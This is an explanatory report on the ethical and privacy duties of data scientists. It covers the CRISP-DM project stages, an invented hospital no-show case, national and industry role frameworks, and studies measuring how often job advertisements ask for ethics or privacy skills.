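# Ethics and privacy as duties of data scientists: what is required and what is done

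## What is a data scientist, and which ethical and privacy problems arise in the work?

A data scientist draws findings or predictions from data using statistics, programming and machine learning (in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of a programmer's instructions). Banks, insurers, hospitals and government departments employ data scientists to forecast demand, detect fraud, sort applicants and advise managers. Much of the data is personal, meaning that it describes identifiable living people, and organisations often use the results to decide how to treat those people. Employers, professional bodies and legislators have therefore come to expect data scientists to notice and deal with ethical problems in their own projects, especially privacy problems.

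### The occupation and its neighbours

According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics profile *Data Scientists* (2025), a data scientist works out which data would be useful, collects and cleans them, builds and tests models, presents the findings in charts and recommends a course of action to the business. The Bureau counted 245,900 such jobs in 2024 and projects 328,300 by 2034, a rise of 34 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations.

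The term "data science" is older than the job, and Cao (2016), in *Data Science*, traces it to the preface of a 1974 book on computing by Naur. The statistician Jeff Wu suggested renaming statistics "data science" in 1997, and another statistician, William Cleveland, proposed in 2001 to widen statistics by working with computer scientists. David Donoho still doubted in 2015 that data science and statistics differ. Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, discussed the textbook *Data Science in Context* (2022) in an interview with the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. He said that without very large data sets, the work would still be part of statistics. His co-author Alfred Spector added that the field has two sides, one that gives insight to people and one that lets programs reach conclusions. The second raises the ethical stakes because a program may act on thousands of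 people before anyone checks its conclusions, whereas a person reading a chart can think before acting.

Civil Service Careers' *Data*, a page for recruits to the British civil service, distinguishes data engineers, who build the systems that move and store data, from data analysts, who find patterns and share their findings, and data scientists, who build models and tools. Statisticians are harder to distinguish from data scientists. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Mathematicians and Statisticians* (2025), statisticians design the surveys and experiments that produce data, and they usually need a master's degree, while data scientists typically need a bachelor's. But O*NET OnLine, a US database of occupations, lists designing surveys and opinion polls among its sixteen tasks for data scientists. Respondents to the consultation behind the Royal Statistical Society's *The Future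 Statistician* (2026) asked for a clearer identity that would set statisticians apart from other analysts.

The division of labour matters for ethics because it affects who can catch a problem. An engineer may control who can open a table without ever learning what the model does with it, and an analyst may see the results but never the raw records. The data scientist commonly handles the question, the data and the model, and so has more chances than most to see how they fit together.

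### The usual stages of a project

An analytics project starts with a question and some data and ends in a report, a model or a tool that people act on. The best-known description of how such a project runs is CRISP-DM, the Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining ("data mining" was the 1990s term for searching large data sets for useful patterns). DaimlerChrysler, SPSS and NCR conceived it in late 1996 and developed it with European Commission funding. In *CRISP-DM 1.0*, Chapman, Clinton and colleagues (2000) divide a project into six phases and 24 tasks, and expect teams to move back and forth between the phases.

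| Phase | Tasks | What the guide contains on permission, ethics or harm |
|---|---|---|
| Business understanding | Determine business objectives, assess the situation, set data mining goals, plan the project | Listing "legal or ethical constraints"; capturing requirements on security and privacy; making sure of permission to use the data |
| Data understanding | Collect, describe and explore the data, verify their quality | Nothing specific |
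| Data preparation | Select, clean, construct, integrate and format the data | Nothing specific |
| Modelling | Select a technique, design the test, build and assess the model | Nothing specific |
| Evaluation | Evaluate results, review the process, decide next steps | A check that the team used only attributes it was allowed to use |
| Deployment | Plan deployment and monitoring, report, review the project | A question about when to stop using the result |

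The guide by Chapman and colleagues has no phase or task for ethics. It mentions ethical constraints once and privacy once, both in the advice on the first phase. The risks that Chapman and colleagues tell teams to list are risks to the project, such as a competitor getting there first or the funding running out. Their example of classification is a bank that combines payment records with sex, age and income to mark new customers as good or bad credit risks, and they do not comment on whether sex should be included.

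*Foundations and Scoping of Data Science* (2023) acknowledges doubts about whether CRISP-DM, whose guide dates from 2000, suits modern data science, but still calls it the common lifecycle model in industry. *Data Science Methodologies* (2021), a review of nineteen methods, cites a poll by the website KDnuggets in which 43 per cent of respondents used CRISP-DM, more than any rival. The reviewers gave it and twelve of the other methods a score of zero for attention to data security and privacy. *Data Justice in Practice* (2022) makes a similar criticism of project lifecycle models in general.

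Practice seems to follow the model. *Integrative Analysis of Risk Management Methodologies in Data Science Projects* (2025), which covers case studies from industry, education and environmental work, found that teams went through the six phases fairly uniformly and concentrated on strictly technical matters. Published case studies include only what teams chose to report, so some teams may have discussed privacy at length and left it out.

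### A problem at each stage

An invented case shows what can go wrong. A hospital wants fewer missed appointments and asks its data scientists for help.

In the business understanding phase, the manager asks which patients are likely to miss their appointments, so that the clinic can book a second patient into the same slot. Even a perfectly accurate model would give the worst service to people who already struggle to get there, because their slots would be double-booked on the days they do arrive. Asking which patients would come if the hospital arranged transport requires much the same data and does far less harm. Chapman and colleagues warn against "the right answers to the wrong questions" in this phase, but they mean questions that are wrong for the client.

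While exploring the data, the team finds the notes of the hospital's counselling line. The notes mention debts, drinking and family trouble, and they predict absences well. Callers gave that information to get help, and none of them expected it to be used to rank them.

Next the team prepares the data by deleting the names and joining several tables that hold postcode, date of birth and clinic. Each table looks harmless by itself, but one row of the joined table describes the only 91-year-old woman in a village who attends the memory clinic, and any neighbour could identify her. This is re-identification, which means working out who a record belongs to after the names have been removed. Joining tables is a routine CRISP-DM task, and Chapman and colleagues report a rule of thumb that data preparation takes 50 to 70 per cent of a project's time. The model might have worked as well with an age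 band and a rough travel distance instead of the exact details. Using only the personal data that the purpose needs is called data minimisation.

The modelling problem is that a team testing only a model's overall error rate can miss a much higher rate in one group. Suppose a model is wrong about 10 per cent of 10,000 patients. It could be wrong about 8 per cent of the 9,000 who do not need an interpreter (720 mistakes) and 28 per cent of the 1,000 who do (280 mistakes).

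In the evaluation phase, the team reports that its model is 90 per cent accurate. This is true, but 90 per cent of patients turn up, so a rule that predicts every patient will turn up would be just as accurate. The managers do not know this and take the figure as proof that the model works.

A year after deployment, the surgical department starts using the score to decide who gets a place on its waiting list. Nobody built or tested the model for that, and a patient who once missed a check-up because there was no bus now waits longer for an operation. In CRISP-DM, Chapman and colleagues give a change in the application domain as a possible reason to retire a model, so a team that had written this into its monitoring plan would have grounds to object.

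According to *Conscientious Classification* (2019), a guide to avoiding discrimination in models that sort people, discrimination can enter at any stage because most of a data scientist's time goes into somewhat subjective decisions, such as which events to predict, how to sample and clean the data, and how to turn a model's output into a decision about someone. A single ethical check at the start would miss most of these. It would also miss the row that singles out one woman, which did not exist until the team joined the tables.

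In the Communications of the ACM interview, Michael Tingley, an engineering manager at Meta, asked how anyone can think through all the ethical implications before knowing where an investigation will lead. Jeannette Wing, another of the textbook's authors, conceded that nobody can anticipate everything and hoped that teams would return to a checklist at many stages. Her co-author Chris Wiggins put more weight on watching a product after launch. Both answers suit an iterative process better than a single approval at the start does.

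### Privacy, security, confidentiality and fairness

People often run these four words together, and the hospital can get any one of them wrong while getting the others right.

- Privacy concerns which uses of data about people are proper: the hospital violates it by feeding counselling notes into the attendance model, even if everyone who opens them has a valid password.
- Security concerns keeping out those with no right to the data: it breaks down when a thief copies the patient file from an unencrypted laptop.
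- Confidentiality is the duty not to pass on what one has learned in trust: an analyst with every right to see the file breaches it by telling a friend who attends the psychiatric clinic.
- Fairness concerns whether people get the treatment they are due whatever group they belong to: the hospital falls short when patients who need an interpreter lose their slots through wrong predictions more often than others do.

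Progress on one ethical goal can set back another. Wiggins's example is end-to-end encryption, which prevents a messaging company from reading its users' private messages and therefore limits what it can do about abuse on its platform.

Spector describes two separate fairness challenges. The first is building a model that works well for subgroups as well as on average, which can be measured in several ways. The second is choosing the model's goal. If the hospital's team reduced the error rate for patients who need an interpreter to 8 per cent, it would meet the first challenge, but the clinic would still be double-booking the people who find it hardest to come.

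### Four senses of "required"

"Data scientists must protect privacy" can mean four different things, depending on who could hold them to it.

An employer can write ethical duties into the job description. The British government's role description, the Government Digital and Data Profession's *Data scientist* (2025), lists "use data ethically and appropriately" among the tasks, so a manager can appraise someone against it. A professional body can write these duties into a code of conduct. Spector mentions the code of ethics of the ACM, a computing society, and treats truthfulness, capability and integrity as requirements for any data scientist. Such a body can discipline its members but has little power over people who never joined.

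The law can impose the duty even if the contract or the code does not include it. European data protection law places most of its obligations on the data controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data are used, so a legal duty may bind a hospital more directly than its data scientists.

The duty can also be a moral one that no one enforces. For this kind of duty, the textbook starts from the Belmont principles, which a US government commission drew up in the 1970s after serious abuses in publicly funded research. They are respect for persons, beneficence (maximising benefits and weighing them against risks) and justice in how benefits and risks are distributed. Following them later became a condition of some federal funding, which shows how a moral duty can become a rule.

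Something can be a duty in one sense but not in another. The double-booking scheme might break no law or professional code, and the manager asked for it, but the patients would still have a legitimate complaint. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' list of typical duties for data scientists does not include privacy, but that omission does not exempt an American data scientist who works with medical records from health privacy law.

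### When a duty becomes part of the work

A duty in any of these senses can be stated but never put into practice. Wiggins said in the interview that principles are not enough, and that each organisation needs structures that bring them into its process. A duty is operationalised when someone has turned it into a step in the work that meets four tests: a named person is responsible for it, that person does something definite at a known point in the project, the step leaves a record that others can read later, and the outcome can change or stop the project.

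CRISP-DM sets stricter requirements for business success than for ethical constraints. Chapman and colleagues want the team to write down its business success criteria at the start and identify who will judge the subjective ones. In the evaluation phase, the team compares the results with the criteria, records the comparison, and approves only the models that meet them. Ethical constraints also get a step and a record, since the team lists them in the first phase, but the guide assigns nobody to judge them and attaches no consequence if the project conflicts with one.

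The hospital could do better with little effort by requiring its information officer, by name, to search the joined table for rows that single out one patient and sign a dated note before the team can start modelling. An impact assessment is a fuller safeguard of the same kind, in which an organisation analyses the risks to people in writing before the work begins. The tests establish only that someone performs the duty, not how carefully, so an officer who signs without looking would pass them all.

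Good judgement can also stop a project without a formal review. Spector recalled a proposal at Google, about ten years before the interview, to score a population's happiness from its collective searches. The people involved realised that such an influential number would oblige Google to explain publicly how it was calculated, and that the explanation would let others manipulate it, so they dropped the idea. Their objection stopped the work, which many formal reviews have no power to do. But in Spector's telling, they happened to think of it, and no required step would have raised it if they had not.

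## What do official role descriptions require?

A role framework is an official or industry list of the tasks and skills for an occupation. Managers use these lists to write job descriptions, recruit staff and plan training. Public bodies in Britain, the United States and Australia publish frameworks that cover data scientists. So do the European standards body CEN, the privacy professionals' association IAPP, and the makers of SFIA, an international skills list.

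Most of these frameworks include something on ethics or privacy. Core items apply to everyone in the role, but optional items carry much less weight because employers may leave them out of posts that don't call for them.

### Britain: one skill across six grades

The Government Digital and Data Profession divides the civil service's data scientists into six grades and rates them on eight skills, each with four levels: awareness, working, practitioner and expert. One of the eight is "data ethics and privacy", so it is a core skill at every grade.

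| Grade | Mathematics and statistics | Data ethics and privacy | What the person can do about ethics and privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee | Awareness | Awareness | Explain why they matter; find the right channel for an ethical issue, with support |
| Associate | Working | Working | Apply basic principles under supervision; report risks through the right channels |
| Data scientist | Practitioner | Practitioner | Identify and address concerns with stakeholders; follow new developments; challenge proposed ethics policies |
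| Principal | Expert | Practitioner | The same as a data scientist |
| Lead | Expert | Expert | Oversee compliance across the organisation; develop an ethical framework and a culture to go with it |
| Head of data science | Expert | Expert | The same as a lead |

If the hospital with the missed appointments used these grades, a trainee who came across the counselling notes would know, with some help, whom to ask about them. An associate would report the risk. A data scientist would work with the clinic manager to decide what to do, and a lead could write a rule to keep such notes out of every later project.

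A data scientist who becomes a principal must be expert in mathematics, data engineering, innovation and programming, but can stay at practitioner level in ethics. Principals also stay at practitioner level in business impact, product delivery and developing other people's skills, so ethics is not singled out. But principals often manage teams, and they need no more skill in privacy than the data scientists who work for them.

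The skill levels describe abilities, under the words "You can". A separate summary for each grade describes what people will do, in milder verbs. Trainees and associates will "be aware of ethical considerations". Data scientists will build complex solutions "whilst understanding any ethical considerations", and principals will "appreciate and understand data ethics". Leads "navigate ethical and data challenges", and only the head will "lead on ethics". Apart from the general instruction to use data ethically, a data scientist could satisfy every line of the summary without raising a concern. The practitioner's power to challenge covers only proposed data ethics policies, not proposed projects.

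The current wording dates from 30 May 2025. According to the release notes, the new skill replaced three older ones, including "ethics and privacy (data science)" (Government Digital and Data, 2026). Data scientists now share it with data analysts, machine learning engineers and data governance managers. The August 2025 update changed only the usual civil service pay grades for heads of data science, and the notes list no change to the data scientist role in the following year. In August 2026, the "data ethicist" role became "data and AI ethicist" and gained two new levels.

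The Government Analysis Function's *Role profile*, a second official profile, puts more weight on the law. It requires data scientists to "work within the data science ethics framework" and comply with the General Data Protection Regulation, the Data Protection Act and equality law. They must also be able to explain ethical issues to lawyers, policy colleagues and ministers. The level required at each grade is the same as in the other framework, including the lower level for principals.

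For health and care, the Federation for Informatics Professionals (FEDIP) publishes a profile of the principal data scientist. Its summary repeats the government's description of a head of data science almost word for word, so a "principal" in a hospital trust holds a more senior post than a "principal" in a ministry. The profile also adds much more definite duties. The principal is accountable for the organisation's approach to quality assurance and ethics, plans and resources this work, and reviews audit results. The principal must also develop ways of "evidencing how such considerations are taken into account", one of the few requirements for a written record in these frameworks.

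### The United States: missing tasks and "additional" ones

O*NET OnLine bases its lists on surveys of people about their work, so the lists describe jobs more than they prescribe duties. None of its sixteen tasks for data scientists, or the sixteen "detailed work activities" under them, mentions ethics, privacy or security. Yet one of the tasks is choosing the variables for models that predict outcomes such as "healthcare use", which is hard to do without patient records.

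O*NET's profile of data scientists lists no ethics or privacy tasks. The closest item is "Integrity", one of six work styles, which O*NET defines as a tendency to be honest and ethical at work. This is a character trait that an employer can look for in an interview, not a task it can assign. The absence of these tasks is weak evidence about the occupation, though, because O*NET marks the profile as incomplete and is still collecting data for it.

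The US Department of Defense's *Data Scientist*, a work role in its cyber workforce framework, lists 37 core items and 14 additional ones. Several core items concern security, such as knowledge of cyber threats and of what happens when defences lapse. Ethics appears in the core list once, in a line on laws, policies and "ethics as they relate to cybersecurity", and privacy does not appear.

Six of the 14 additional items concern privacy or ethics. Four of them are things to know:

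- security standards for personally identifiable information
- security standards for health information
- the laws on data privacy and on the government's use of purchased data
- the department's AI Ethical Principles (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable)

The other two are tasks. One is to keep up with developments in those principles, and the other is to "collaborate with appropriate personnel" on personal data, health data and other privacy concerns "for AI solutions". As worded, the second task does not cover a data scientist who runs an ordinary statistical analysis on soldiers' medical records. Every data scientist in the department therefore has to know about security, but privacy is part of the job only in some posts.

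### SFIA and Australia: ethics as a separate skill

With the Skills Framework for the Information Age (SFIA), an employer describes a job by picking skills from a list and setting a level for each, from 1 (follow) to 7 (set strategy).

The skill that most obviously fits a data scientist contains nothing on ethics or privacy. In SFIA's *Data science*, which runs from level 2 to level 6, the closest wording is at level 4, where the person applies industry rules and "anticipates risks and other implications of modelling". The ethical work is in SFIA's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and data ethics*, a skill that first appeared in version 9, the current edition. It has four levels:

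- At level 3, the person supports ethical reviews, carries out basic impact assessments under direction and documents the findings.
- At level 4, the person designs and conducts detailed impact assessments, recommends measures and tries to influence design decisions.
- At level 5, the person reviews and approves impact assessments and audits.
- At level 6, the person sets the direction, defines the governance process and allocates resources.

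These are the most concrete actions in any of the general frameworks. They are optional for data scientists, since an employer can ask for data science at level 4 without asking for the ethics skill. SFIA leaves levels 1 and 2 of the ethics skill undefined because the work needs more autonomy than junior staff have.

A third part of SFIA, *Security, privacy and ethics*, does apply to everybody. It is a generic attribute, meaning a quality expected of any worker at a given level, and it exists at all seven levels. SFIA describes it as a progression from basic awareness to strategic leadership. Because it covers network technicians as well as data scientists, it cannot be specific about models or joined tables.

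The Australian government borrowed much of this structure. The introduction to the Australian Public Service Commission's *APS Data Capability Framework* (2025) calls a strong understanding and application of data ethics a "key expectation" for all data professionals. It expects them to follow their agency's policies, the law and a separate data ethics framework for the public service. It also asks them to consider guidance on governing data about Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. None of the other frameworks has an equivalent.

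The framework then sets out 22 capabilities, and the "Data Science" capability does not mention ethics at any of its six levels. Other capabilities do. Beginners in data governance are expected to recognise the importance of good practice in privacy and ethics, and senior staff in data collection to advise on "ethical considerations". At level 6, which corresponds roughly to a senior manager, the person responsible for analytics "promotes the ethical use of data" and the person responsible for machine learning sets up rules for its ethical use. Someone who read only the data science page would miss the introduction's expectation, which applies to everyone.

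An Australian Public Service role profile of December 2022 listed contributing to "data governance and ethics policies" among the data scientist's own tasks from the intermediate level upwards, but not for beginners. The later framework describes capabilities, whereas the profile described a job, so the change does not show that the government lowered its expectations. However, a manager now has to combine several pages to work out what the duty is.

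### Europe: comply, and be aware

The newest framework is CEN's *AI Professional Role Profiles and Educational Profiles*, published in June 2026 as CEN Workshop Agreement (CWA) 18398. According to StandICT.eu's *CEN Workshop Agreement AI Professional Role Profiles and AI Educational Profiles*, such an agreement is not an official standard, and CEN's national members are not accountable for its content. CEN-CENELEC's *A new CEN Workshop Agreement to support AI skills and professionalism* (2026) presents the framework as a reference point for a young profession, not an exhaustive list of roles.

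CEN's draft of February 2026 gives data scientists nine main tasks. The last is to "comply with ethical guidelines and legal requirements", and another is to address data security "through active preventative strategies". The draft then lists seven wider topics, including ethics, privacy and security, under the instruction "Be aware of and if applicable, behave proactively in". It does not explain when proactive behaviour is applicable. The workshop took public comments until 5 April (CEN-CENELEC, *Draft CWA for comment*, 2026), so the published wording may differ.

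The draft also rates data scientists on eight competences. Seven are at e-4, the level of a leading expert. The exception is risk management, at e-2, where the person applies "defined risk management practices" within rules that others have set. The British principal is likewise rated higher on technical skills than on the ethical one. But the draft has stronger wording where few readers will look, in the general description of testing at e-4. There, everyone at that level, including data scientists, must ensure "adherence to regulatory, ethical, and internal standards" and advise teams on reducing AI risks.

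Other roles in the draft have more ethics and privacy duties than the data scientist, none of whose deliverables concerns ethics. The data curation lead, who looks after the quality and documentation of data sets, ensures compliance with privacy and ethical requirements and contributes to two ethics documents: a statement of legal and ethical considerations and a set of ethics indicators.

SFIA's *Illustrative levelled role archetypes for CWA 18398 AI Professional Role Profiles* condenses each European role into one line per level. The four lines for data scientists cover methods, models, evidence and standards, but omit the task of complying with ethical guidelines. By contrast, a product designer at level 4 addresses "ethical considerations", and a "Responsible AI Officer" carries out the reviews and impact assessments. SFIA presents the lines as a starting point for employers to adapt,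 but an employer who copied them unchanged would give data scientists no ethical duty beyond the one that every worker has. Ethics specialists now have their own European competence standard, listed in EVS's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2026).

### What privacy professionals ask for

IAPP's *Data Scientist (including AI)*, a one-page sheet from July 2025, asks the most of an ordinary data scientist. An advisory board of privacy engineers wrote it, and five of its six tasks describe a definite activity:

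- extracting insights using only "necessary, proportionate data", which is data minimisation
- applying techniques that protect people's records, such as differential privacy, which adds measured random noise so that the results reveal very little about any one person
- conducting privacy impact assessments "during the planning and design phases" and identifying what would reduce the risks
- using data for the purpose people gave it for, and keeping track of where it came from and what they consented to
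- identifying and correcting bias in models, and guarding against models that infer sensitive facts

The sixth is to work closely with privacy engineers, lawyers and compliance staff.

At the hospital, the first task would have meant replacing the exact date of birth with an age band, and the fourth would have meant keeping the counselling notes out of the model. The impact assessment is also the only duty in these profiles that requires an ordinary data scientist to carry out a specific analysis at a fixed point in the project.

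The IAPP sheet is not binding, however, because IAPP is a membership body with no authority over employers. Its members also have a professional interest in privacy skills, and the sheet's recommended tools include the Certified Information Privacy Technologist qualification, which IAPP awards. One of the sheet's measures of success is "a record free of privacy violations", but a data scientist could have such a record through good practice or because they failed to notice violations.

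### The wording compared

| Framework | Operative wording | Core or optional for data scientists | Action demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital and Data Profession (UK) | "Data ethics and privacy" | Core, at all six grades | Raise issues when junior, address them at mid-grade, oversee compliance when senior |
| Government Analysis Function (UK) | "Work within the data science ethics framework" | Core | Comply with named laws; explain ethical issues to others |
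| FEDIP (UK health and care) | "Lead on ethics" | Core for the most senior post | Run the organisation's ethics work and produce evidence of it |
| O*NET OnLine (US) | "Integrity" | A work style; no task | None |
| US Department of Defense | "Ethics as they relate to cybersecurity" | Core | Know |
| US Department of Defense | "Collaborate with appropriate personnel" on privacy | Additional | Work with others, on AI projects |
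| SFIA, data science skill | "Anticipates risks and other implications of modelling" | Core, from level 4 | Foresee problems |
| SFIA, AI and data ethics skill | "Conducts detailed impact assessments" | Optional; a separate skill | Assess at levels 3 and 4, approve at level 5, set direction at level 6 |
| Australian Public Service Commission | Understanding and application of data ethics | Core in the introduction, absent from the data science capability | Abide by policies and laws |
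| CEN (draft) | "Comply with ethical guidelines and legal requirements" | Core | Comply |
| CEN (draft) | "Be aware of and if applicable, behave proactively in" | Core awareness, conditional action | Be aware |
| IAPP | "Conduct assessments during the planning and design phases" | A listed task, with no force of its own | Assess, limit the data, correct bias |

Most of the verbs fall into four groups, which ask for more and more of the person: be aware, raise, assess and decide.

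The British trainee role, the Defense Department's core item and CEN's seven wider topics require people to **be aware**. A manager can test awareness with a quiz, but a project provides no evidence of it. Everyone on the hospital team could be aware of privacy and still join the tables that single out the 91-year-old.

The duty to **raise** concerns covers the associate who reports risks through the proper channels, the analyst who explains ethical issues to ministers, and the Defense Department's instruction to collaborate. It requires someone to receive those concerns. The British wording relies on suitable channels existing, which may be a fair assumption in a large department but an optimistic one elsewhere.

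**Assess** means producing a judgement that others can read. SFIA's ethics skill and IAPP's sheet both call for impact assessments. The British practitioner role comes close, since practitioners must "identify and address" concerns but do not have to produce a document. CEN's data scientist has a supporting role in identifying and documenting risks.

The authority to decide belongs to senior staff and to people with the separate ethics skill: the SFIA practitioner at level 5 who approves assessments, the British lead who oversees compliance, and the principal in FEDIP's profile. None of the frameworks gives an ordinary data scientist the power to halt a project. Employers may have good reason for that, since a junior analyst often cannot see the legal advice or the benefits to be weighed against the risks. But the person who handles the records may be the first to notice a problem, and still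 depends on someone else being willing to act.

"Comply", the main verb in the European draft, fits none of the four. Complying means obeying existing rules, so a data scientist who only complied could still build the double-booking scheme.

Nearly all of the wording passes the first of the four tests for an operationalised duty, because it assigns the duty to someone. An impact assessment also passes the second and third, because it gives that person a definite task and leaves a record. Whether it passes the fourth, that the outcome can change or stop the project, depends on what the approver at SFIA's level 5 does with a bad assessment, which SFIA does not prescribe.

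### Limits of role descriptions as evidence

Real jobs often differ from official role descriptions. CEN's draft describes its profiles as archetypes and warns that in small organisations one person often fills several roles. A small company's only data scientist may therefore also be its risk manager and data curation lead, with duties that the draft divides among three people. In a large company, a data scientist with the same profile might never meet the person in charge of ethics.

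Some of the wording has also been copied from one document to another with little adjustment. FEDIP's profile for health and care expects the principal data scientist to brief ministers and "represent the department", duties that suit a government department but make little sense in a hospital. If nobody adapted those lines, the line about leading on ethics may not describe the post accurately either.

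The omission of privacy from a role description is just as hard to interpret. SFIA's data science skill omits it partly because another part of the framework covers it for everyone, while O*NET's profile omits it but the survey is still under way. Neither omission shows that American or European data scientists ignore privacy. Similarly, the British framework lists ethics as one of eight skills, but that doesn't show how much time data scientists spend on it. None of these bodies publishes, alongside its framework, how often data scientists raise a concern or what happens afterwards.

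An employer also has to choose which items to keep. The choice may show first in its job advertisements, and more plainly in how it judges performance. The European draft gives every role a key performance indicator. The data curation lead's is whether data sets meet agreed quality and governance standards. The data scientist's is the "value and effectiveness of data analytics and related business insights", so a data scientist who spent a week removing identifying details from a table would not score better on that measure unless the insights improved.

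## How often do job advertisements ask for ethics or privacy?

Job advertisements give an early sign of whether employers adopt what role frameworks say about ethics. Researchers have searched millions of advertisements for ethical terms, mostly advertisements for work with artificial intelligence (AI), a category that includes many data scientists. The share containing such terms varied between studies from less than 0.5 per cent to about 10 per cent, mainly because the researchers searched for different words.

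### How researchers count advertisements

Researchers usually start with a program that copies advertisements from job sites. Gunklach, Nadj and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Unicorn?*, ran theirs on four sites twice a week in May and June 2023 and collected 30,397 advertisements for data work. Employers republish jobs with a new contact name or a corrected spelling, and each extra copy gives that employer more weight, so the researchers removed near-duplicates. They also removed advertisements that were not in English, which left 16,348.

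The result also depends on whether researchers measure the share of AI advertisements or of all advertisements. *Emerging trends in AI skill demand across 14 OECD countries*, by Borgonovi, Calvino and colleagues, found that AI jobs made up less than 1 per cent of all online vacancies between 2019 and 2022. (The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries.) Even if every AI advertisement mentioned ethics, those advertisements would therefore be less than 1 per cent of the online total.

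A program finds the matches by searching for words on a list. This takes little effort, but it does not distinguish advertisements that ask the applicant to protect people's privacy from those that only explain how the employer will store the application form. Yener, Hassan and Bashir (2026) tried to solve this problem in *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?*, a study of US advertisements for privacy jobs from the summer of 2025. They kept an advertisement only if its title contained one of their search terms and its description gave the person a privacy responsibility. This, together with the removal of incomplete texts, cut their collection from 2,254 advertisements to 1,143. They also read 100 random advertisements, but only to find terms missing from their lists, so they do not know how many of their matches are wrong.

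### A broad list of skills: about 10 per cent

Wiese, Rathinam and colleagues (2025), in *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market*, studied the 4,457,851 US advertisements from 2018 to 2023 in Lightcast's data that named at least one of 72 AI skills, such as data mining or deep learning. Lightcast collects advertisements from over 65,000 websites. The researchers searched for 30 ethics skills and 58 governance skills, where governance means the policies and oversight that keep AI systems within the rules. Their examples include fairness, bias and privacy for ethics, and compliance, risk management and stakeholder engagement for governance.

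Around 6 per cent of AI advertisements asked for such skills in 2018 and around 10 per cent in 2023. The number of AI advertisements nearly doubled by 2022, then fell almost to its 2018 level in 2023, when technology companies were laying off staff. Since the totals for 2018 and 2023 are similar, the share rose because employers posted more advertisements asking for these skills, not just because other AI jobs disappeared.

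The figures of 6 and 10 per cent probably describe each list separately. Over the six years, 388,107 advertisements matched the ethics list, 367,439 matched the governance list, and 114,913 matched both. This means 640,633 advertisements, or 14.4 per cent of the total, matched at least one list, which is too high to be the average of a share that rose from 6 to 10 per cent.

Wiese and colleagues found that 2.69 per cent of data scientist advertisements in 2023, or about one in 37, asked for ethics skills. This share was among the five highest of any occupation. Computer and information research scientists ranked first with 4.95 per cent, and financial specialists fifth with 2.27 per cent.

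Data scientists are also in the top five for governance skills, but their share is less certain. In the accepted manuscript, the governance table gives the same five percentages as the ethics table, in the same order, for a different list of occupations. One set of percentages is probably a copying mistake. The ethics figures seem more reliable because the article's text separately gives "nearly 5%" for the research scientists and over 2% for the financial specialists.

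The 2.69 per cent is much lower than the share for AI advertisements in general, partly because it is a share of all data scientist advertisements, including those that name no AI skill. But most data scientist advertisements probably do name one, so ethics and governance terms must also be more common in advertisements for other AI-related jobs. Wiese and colleagues conclude that these skills "are becoming core requirements" for data scientists, among others. That is hard to accept for 2023, when about 36 in every 37 data scientist advertisements did not ask for the ethics skills.

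To find out what else employers want from people with ethics skills, Wiese and colleagues calculated location quotients. A location quotient compares how common something is in one group with how common it is overall:

LQ = (k ÷ n) ÷ (P ÷ N)

Here n is the number of advertisements in the group, k of which ask for the skill, and N is the number of all advertisements, P of which ask for it. In Wiese and colleagues' example, a skill appears in 4 per cent of AI ethics advertisements and 1 per cent of all advertisements, so its quotient is 4. A quotient above 1 means that the skill is more common in the group than elsewhere. The skill can still be uncommon in the group, as in this example, where 96 per cent of the AI ethics advertisements do not mention it.

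Cybersecurity, risk management, business strategy and a group of skills called "Regulation and Legal Compliance" all scored highly among the ethics advertisements. The last result is partly circular, because Lightcast's classification puts "Data Ethics" and "Knowledge of Data Privacy Laws" in that group, and Wiese and colleagues had picked the advertisements because they contained skills of this kind.

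### A short list of phrases: 1 per cent or so

*Few Employers Ask for "Ethical AI" Skills in Job Postings* (Bittle, 2023) also used Lightcast's US data but applied a much stricter rule, counting an advertisement only if it combined "AI" or "artificial intelligence" with "ethical", "ethics", "responsible" or "trustworthy". Of 113,568 advertisements for AI skills in the first part of 2023, 0.47 per cent (about 530) met this rule, four times the share in 2019.

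The OECD and Lightcast searched AI job advertisements in 14 countries for phrases such as "AI ethics", "responsible AI" and "ethical AI", in English and in the local official languages. According to the Wall Street Examiner's *Are Ethics Taking a Backseat in AI Jobs?*, an average of less than 2 per cent of the advertisements contained such phrases, although the share rose in most of the countries between 2019 and 2022.

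Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, published a larger comparison in June 2025. It looked for terms including "responsible AI", "ethical AI", "AI ethics", "AI governance" and "AI safety", and their translations. Across 22 countries, an average of 0.9 per cent of AI job advertisements used one of these terms, up from almost none in 2019. The share was 1.7 per cent in the Netherlands, 1.2 per cent in the United Kingdom and 1 per cent in the United States.

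The US figures also differ by occupation. Between April 2024 and March 2025, employers used the terms in 3.5 per cent of AI advertisements for legal jobs, 2.3 per cent in banking and finance, 2.3 per cent in research and development, and 1.7 per cent in education. The shares were lower for technical jobs. Hiring Lab suggests this is because lawyers and bankers have to use AI within strict rules. The difference may arise just as much because a law firm has little reason to mention AI unless the job involves AI's legal risks, while a software company mentions AI in advertisements for all sorts of work.

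### Why the same advertisements can give 1 per cent or 10

Wiese and colleagues and Bittle both used Lightcast's US data, and both covered 2023. One count is around 10 per cent and the other is 0.47 per cent. Neither the country nor the data source can explain this roughly twentyfold difference.

The two studies do count different sets of advertisements. Wiese and colleagues' 72 skills include DevOps (a way of running software development and operations together) and automation, and they bring in an average of 743,000 advertisements a year, far more than Bittle's total. But adding general software jobs would normally make ethical terms rarer, not more common, so the keyword lists must account for most of the gap. Outsiders can't work out how much of it comes from any one word, because Wiese and colleagues' contract with Lightcast kept them from publishing the final lists.

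An invented example shows how the lists produce such different answers. Suppose two researchers search the same 1,000 advertisements for AI-related jobs. One searches for phrases such as "responsible AI", and the other also searches for "privacy", "compliance" and "risk management". A third person reads all 1,000 and notes which ones give the applicant an ethical or privacy task.

| Terms in the advertisement | Advertisements | Matches on the short list | Matches on the broad list | A real ethical or privacy task |
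|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Responsible AI" or a similar phrase | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| "Privacy" only | 20 | 0 | 20 | 8 |
| "Compliance" only | 30 | 0 | 30 | 5 |
| "Risk management" only | 40 | 0 | 40 | 2 |
| None of these | 900 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 100 (10%) | 25 (2.5%) |

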